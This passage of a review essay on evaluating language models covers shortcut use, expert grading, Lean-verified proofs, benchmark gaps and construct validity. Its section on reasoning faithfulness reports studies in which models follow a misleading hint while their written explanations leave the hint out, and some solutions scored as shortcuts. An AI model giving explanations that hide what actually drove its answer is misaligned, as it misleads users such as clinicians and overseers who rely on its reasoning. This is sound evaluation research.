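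There is some evidence that shortcuts were undercounted. When Ren and colleagues used the expert labels to correct the rates from their earlier, single-model judge for the three strongest models they had tested at that stage, the estimates rose from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. This makes a lower bound plausible for the share of all those models' solutions that use shortcuts, but does not establish one for the share of correct answers that do, or for the other eight models.

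### Where experts could disagree

Only one expert labeled each solution, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have agreed. The panel's 75% agreement with the experts would be close to human performance if experts match each other 80% of the time, but poor if they match 95% of the time. Some experts marked their own labels as borderline.

One of Ren and colleagues' main examples shows how disputable the line is. A problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, looked for primes near it and multiplied them until a set matched. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the model used a numerical search instead of the intended derivation and verified only that the product matched. But every whole number has just one prime factorisation, so a match proves that these are the right primes. The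 solution therefore passes the third test, and the complaint is justified only if the problem was meant to test a skill other than searching. Many mathematicians would probably call the search a sensible method.

The thallium case is also debatable, because the 81% figure does rule out both alternatives that the model failed to check. The hanging rope case is much clearer, because nothing in the model's working established the rope's shape.

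Faulty questions add to the uncertainty. The experts found that about 3% of the sampled items had wrong reference answers or impossible conditions, and two of these items led the earlier judge to flag solutions wrongly. The true share may be higher, given how many faults Ansari and colleagues found in HLE's physics questions. Before using DAA to rank models, researchers should have at least two experts grade each solution, ideally after agreeing on which methods are acceptable for each question, and should publish the disputed cases.

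### Did the written reasoning produce the answer?

Experts who grade a derivation can judge whether it justifies the answer. The model may still have reached the answer another way, and the evidence suggests that whether it does so depends on the task.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct step-by-step solutions, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. For example, they might change a 2 to a 7, or insert a confident statement that a wrong option was right. If the final answer changed, the written step had influenced it. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024:

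| Benchmark | Accuracy before the change | Ignored the error | Corrected it openly | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model followed the errors more often on tasks it found harder. GSM8K had received different types of errors from the other two benchmarks, so Jia and Mu also swapped the error types. Misleading statements spread to the answer in 6.5% of GSM8K cases, while changed numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on a hard arithmetic task, so difficulty mattered more than the type of error.

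The last column is the most reliable, because two people agreed in all 500 cases on whether the model had followed the error. The split between ignoring the error and correcting it varied enormously with the judge's instructions. Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning. A milder reading is that it ignored one bad step, since it could still work from the question and the earlier steps. The three models in the study had seven to nine billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones.

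A model's written reasoning can also influence its answer while leaving out what the model was responding to. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. The sentence either gave a made-up clinical fact supporting a wrong option or only asserted that the option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the made-up fact and 49% of the time after the assertion. Two open-weight models had higher rates.

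On a subset of 1,153 questions, the models failed to mention the misleading sentence in 2 to 19% of their reasoning traces (the working they produce before responding) and, depending on the model and the type of sentence, in 10 to 93% of their visible responses. GPT-5.4 didn't mention the bare assertion in 87% of its responses, and 61% of those responses gave the asserted answer. A doctor reading one of them would see a medical argument and no sign that the assertion had prompted it.

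Linzmayer and Elhadad then took 40 traces in which the smallest model had followed the misleading sentence without mentioning it. They cut each trace off at various points, attached it to the original question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish. The partial trace alone could still lead the model to the wrong answer, which became the more likely outcome about a third of the way through a typical trace when the misleading sentence had been a made-up fact, and nearly three quarters of the way through when it had been a bare assertion.

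Experts should grade the full reasoning trace when it is available, and repeat some questions with a misleading hint added or removed. If the answer follows the hint but the explanation leaves it out, the explanation is incomplete, even if each step looks sound.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can use formal proofs to verify an argument without relying on a reader's judgement. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking, and Lean is a widely used language for writing such proofs.

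On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it on four grounds:

1. The statement of the hypothesis was correct. It came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
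2. The code compiled without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

Shortcuts are largely not a concern here, because Lean rejects any step that is not justified. Claude may have guessed some of the steps, but a guess that passes the check establishes the theorem as well as a derivation would. With ordinary solutions, a grader has to decide whether an unexplained step is justified.

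Lean checks only what the code states. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, examined 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code. In around 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proved only an intermediate corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

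A valid formal proof also does not show that the written proof it was translated from is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that a model translating a written proof into Lean can change its meaning until the code compiles. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. This limits the use of Lean for grading a model's explanations, and most questions in chemistry or medicine have no formal version to check.

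Mathematicians could be sure from a checked proof that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was true before they could follow why. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks, which accepted all 175,187 files, and began a readable account with help from AI models. The second draft, dated 22 November, was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that the draft itself did not prove.

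## Whether the gap persists in the strongest models, and what it shows

Models now solve problems that earlier models could not, but higher scores do not show whether they rely less on shortcuts. Researchers can test this by measuring the gap between a model's score on an ordinary test and its score on a version altered so that the shortcut no longer works. Most experiments so far used different models, items and prompts, so comparing their results would not show whether the gap between the two scores is shrinking.

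### How to compare gaps

These invented scores are for a test with two equally common labels, where guessing gives 50%.

| | Ordinary test | Altered test | Gap | Above-chance performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80% | 65% | 15 points | 50% |
| Newer model A | 90% | 85% | 5 points | 88% |
| Newer model B | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 63% |
| Newer model C | 90% | 65% | 25 points | 38% |
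| People | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 89% |

All the newer models score ten points higher than the older one on the ordinary test. Model A improved even more on the altered test, and its remaining gap is no larger than the human gap, so harder items could explain all of it. Model C improved only where the shortcut works. Model B has the same gap as the older model but keeps more of its above-chance performance, so both measures are worth reporting. Without the human group, a researcher would wrongly treat five points of every model's gap as a weakness of the model.

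The comparison should also use the same items, prompts and reasoning settings for each model, and report a confidence interval for the difference between their gaps. With 500 ordinary and 500 altered items, the ten-point difference between the older model's gap and model A's has a rough 95% interval of 3 to 17 points. With 100 of each, the interval runs from −5 to 25. If each altered item is an edit of an ordinary one, the bootstrap should resample the two as a pair.

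Part of a gap may come from inconsistency in a model's answers. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates how much answers vary when the same prompt is repeated from how much they vary when irrelevant details of the prompt change. It measures both kinds of variation in current models and in a series of OpenAI models going back to GPT-4. Successive versions within one family make a cleaner comparison than models from different companies, which differ in many ways besides strength. Ren and colleagues also compared versions within a family and found that shortcut rates mostly fell from one version to the next.

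### Executive decisions graded by experts

Some recent studies compare strong models with experts on demanding work, but without an altered test. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) recruited 47 people with professional experience in finance, marketing, business or product management in Europe. These professionals wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on, such as a personnel decision in Germany that requires involving the works council. The questions had no single correct answer, so the person who wrote each one also wrote a checklist of five to ten things that a good answer would do.

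Two experts graded every response without knowing which model had written it. They marked each checklist item as met, partly met or missed, scored each response from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and ranked all the responses to each question. A response "solved" a question if it averaged at least 3 on the five qualities and met at least 60% of the checklist. The grading took more than 4,000 hours.

| | Questions solved | Checklist met | Average quality | Ranked first |
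|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (33 questions) | 92.4% | 94.9% | 4.33 | 74.2% |
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 61.9% | 4.14 | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 58.4% | 3.91 | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 51.5% | 3.78 | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 47.5% | 3.64 | 7.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 42.9% | 3.41 | 5.0% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 37.8% | 3.04 | 5.7% |

Arnal and colleagues conclude that the models fall well short of professional standards. But the size of the shortfall is doubtful because the experts who wrote the 33 human answers had also written the questions and checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. Each question or checklist had also been revised, about 30 times on average, until Claude Haiku 4.5 met no more than 60% of the checklist. As with ANLI, choosing items that a model fails makes models look worse.

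The quality scores, which depend less directly on the checklists, show a much smaller difference. On 32 questions with expert-written answers, Fable 5 averaged 4.15, close to the experts' 4.33. Graders still ranked the expert's answer above all six models' answers 74% of the time, so the experts probably had a real advantage. A fairer human comparison group would be experts who had not seen the checklists.

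The graders often disagreed about how to order the responses. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.34 for direct rankings and 0.43 for rankings based on the checklists. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so without ties, 0.34 means they agreed on about 67% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The overall order of the models is far more reliable than any single judgement because it averages over hundreds of questions, and the ten harshest and ten most lenient graders produced almost the same order.

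An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other, with a τ of 0.47 to 0.51. Arnal and colleagues call this an artefact, because the judge exaggerated the differences between strong and weak models. But stretching the scores alone can't raise τ, which depends only on their order. A better reason for caution is that a judge could get a positive τ by ranking the models in the same order on every question, regardless of their answers.

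### Where models come closer to experts

Models did better on a reading task in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026). Seven specialists answered structured questions about 24 research papers on whether a virus similar to one found in mouse tumours causes breast cancer in people, with three specialists reading each paper. The researchers then added a model's answers to the specialists' answers and checked whether average agreement fell.

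It did not fall detectably for GPT-5 or the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash too often concluded that a paper met the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. The models were still weak at checking a paper's methods and spotting contradictions within it.

This test is easier to pass than it sounds. Three experts make three pairs, and adding a model makes six, so only half of the comparisons involve the model. If the experts matched each other 70% of the time and the model matched them 60%, the average would fall only to 65%. Failing to detect a fall is also weaker evidence than passing a test with a margin fixed in advance, such as those by Calderon and colleagues and Omar and colleagues.

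The three experts had a Krippendorff's α of only 0.34 on multiple-choice questions. At least two of them agreed 92% of the time, but three people guessing among four options would do so 62.5% of the time. The result shows that GPT-5 answered much like a member of this panel, but the panel was not a very precise standard.

*What Users Cannot See* (2026) also illustrates how averaging the experts' scores can make a model look better than it is. The study compares ratings of emotional-support responses on three qualities. The last column below gives an estimate of how well a third, equally reliable expert would agree with the average of two.

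| Quality | Two experts with each other (weighted κ) | Claude Sonnet 5 with the experts' average | Another expert with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.72 | about 0.84 |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.65 | about 0.75 |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.65 | about 0.48 |

The estimate is κ/√((1 + κ)/2), which treats κ as a correlation. It is higher than the agreement between two experts because averaging cancels some of their individual errors. By this standard, the model falls short on the first two qualities and may exceed an expert on the third. But with only 60 items, the 95% interval for the experts' 0.40 is 0.04 to 0.64, which is too wide to be conclusive.

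Outperforming human annotators proves less when the annotators are weak. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), students labeled how speakers express feelings and opinions in TED talks. Their agreement was poor, and the models came closer than they did to a senior linguist's labels, with an F1 score of 0.77 after fine-tuning. Because that linguist alone supplied the gold standard, we don't know how closely another expert would match it.

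### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Whether a gap says something about a model or about a test depends on the test's construct validity. Researchers can look for several kinds of evidence:

- Content: the items cover the whole ability. Problems from a competition without calculators, for example, use convenient numbers, so they say little about arithmetic with awkward ones.
- Prediction: the score forecasts performance in real use.
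- Convergence: the score rises and falls with scores on other tests of the same ability.
- Discrimination: the score is less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities.

Benchmark papers often give little evidence that their benchmarks measure what they are meant to. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of the definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence of construct validity, 32% compared models with people, and 16% used statistical tests or reported uncertainty when comparing results. The reviewers agreed only moderately with each other, averaging 0.52 after correction for chance on 46 papers that two of them read. The percentages describe what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid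 even if its creators never argued that it was.

Bean and colleagues recommend using error analysis to check a benchmark's validity. If a model fails mathematics problems because it misreads them, for instance, the score partly measures reading. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but would separate the contributions of reading, reasoning and arithmetic before treating it as a test of reasoning.

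Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested convergence and discrimination directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. In a subset of the benchmarks covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

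The clearest case is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of bias or poor reasoning. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

The overlap between reasoning and knowledge is harder to interpret. Scores on the two could correlate across language models because larger models do better at both. Vocabulary and arithmetic scores would also correlate strongly among children aged five to fifteen, because older children do better at both, but that would not make them the same ability.

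Kearns (2025) tries to separate the two in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The method assumes that a model's size influences a small number of underlying abilities, that these abilities influence its scores, and that each score also contains measurement error. Kearns fitted this to the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Ordinary factor analysis, which looks for abilities without considering size, had found one dominant ability that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared and was closely related to size. With size included, that ability disappeared and several narrower ones emerged, such as simple counting and keeping track of changes over several steps.

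The new method also predicted scores on most left-out tasks better than an alternative based on scaling laws, which relate performance to model size. But Kearns named the abilities after seeing which tasks went together, and a shortcut that works on several tasks would look just like an ability. The method also requires a model's parameter count, which companies often keep secret for their strongest models.

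Some disagreements about validity begin with how the task is defined. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023) asked 46 NLP practitioners, mostly academics, how clearly the field defines eight tasks. They rated NLI and sentiment analysis among the least clear, and ratings for NLI ranged from 2 to 6 on a six-point scale. They also tended to rate benchmarks lower for tasks they considered poorly defined. The survey measured impressions and had no questions about specific benchmarks, so it can't show which ones are faulty.

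Subramonian and colleagues distinguish disagreement about what a task is from disagreement about how to measure it. The first kind includes disagreement about which methods a person may use. Someone who thinks NLI requires comparing two sentences will reject an answer based on the hypothesis alone, even if the label is right.

### What a gap implies

Some researchers see shortcuts as evidence that models lack understanding. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, argues that models do well on NLI items similar to their training data but much worse on others, and infers that they recognise patterns without reasoning more deeply. The inference is reasonable if people don't show the same drop, and someone who can spot a contradiction in a photo caption can usually spot one in a news report. However, the drop may also be partly due to different labelling conventions in the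 new items.

Lappin reviews research on grammar that gives another reason for caution. Several older models did worse than chance on sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", where the model has to match "holds" to "man". A later study gave two versions of another model, Chinchilla, a couple of examples before testing them, and even the smaller version did at least as well as people. The later study changed both the model and the prompt, but its results show that the earlier failures did not reflect a limit of language models in general.

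Other researchers blame the test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis support them by tracing the contrast between MNLI and ANLI to the datasets and not the models. On this view, a good score without the premise shows only that the benchmark is easy to exploit. But a faulty benchmark cannot explain BERT's failures on HANS, whose labels were mostly correct. A test can also be flawed and the model shallow at the same time, as with BERT and the argument comprehension test.

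Understanding may instead be a matter of degree and differ between tasks. This would fit the findings that models could define concepts but often failed to apply them, and that GPT-5 did better on research papers than later models did on executive decisions. But this view can accommodate any result, so to test it, researchers would have to state in advance which changes to an item a model with a given level of understanding should be able to handle.

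### Rules for invented languages

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, looked for evidence of understanding with tasks where familiar word patterns lead away from the right answer. Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper. The strong version of the idea is that surface patterns, such as which words often occur together, can explain everything these models do.

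The researchers gave the models English descriptions of rules for invented languages, with no examples of correct output. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3 (with and without reasoning), and collected 50 outputs per rule from each.

- Rare letter pairs: when the prompt listed rare pairs but asked for an ordinary English story, they made up about 0.2% of the letter pairs in a typical GPT-4o story. When the prompt called them the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it, they made up 57%.
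- Irrelevant verbs: the models had to add a second verb ending in "-qw" to each main verb. When the instructions also said that its meaning should be unrelated, the added verbs became less similar to the main verbs in every model.
- Translation: the models had to translate between two invented systems under about 15 rules. The ending "-qw" marked the past tense in one system and the future in the other, so copying it would change the meaning.

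A harder translation task required numbers and punctuation that did not appear in the prompt. Qwen3 with reasoning reached a typical similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer (1 means identical), compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen3 occasionally produced exactly the right answer.

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can form abstractions based on meaning, though surface patterns still constrain what the models write. The researchers don't claim to have shown reasoning or human-like understanding. The exact translations are the best evidence, because a model would have to apply many unfamiliar rules at once to produce them. The similarity scores are weaker evidence, because the researchers compared them with scores for random strings. A translation with the right endings but the wrong tenses would also score higher than a random string, so deliberately wrong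 translations would have made a better comparison.

They also warn against trusting benchmarks, because a plausible answer could come from either surface patterns or a grasp of meaning. That argument is sound, but they support it by noting that the models struggle with invented languages despite high benchmark scores, such as OLMo 2's 87.6% on GSM8K. This difference does not show that the benchmarks are invalid, because both tests could be valid and the invented-language tasks may be harder.
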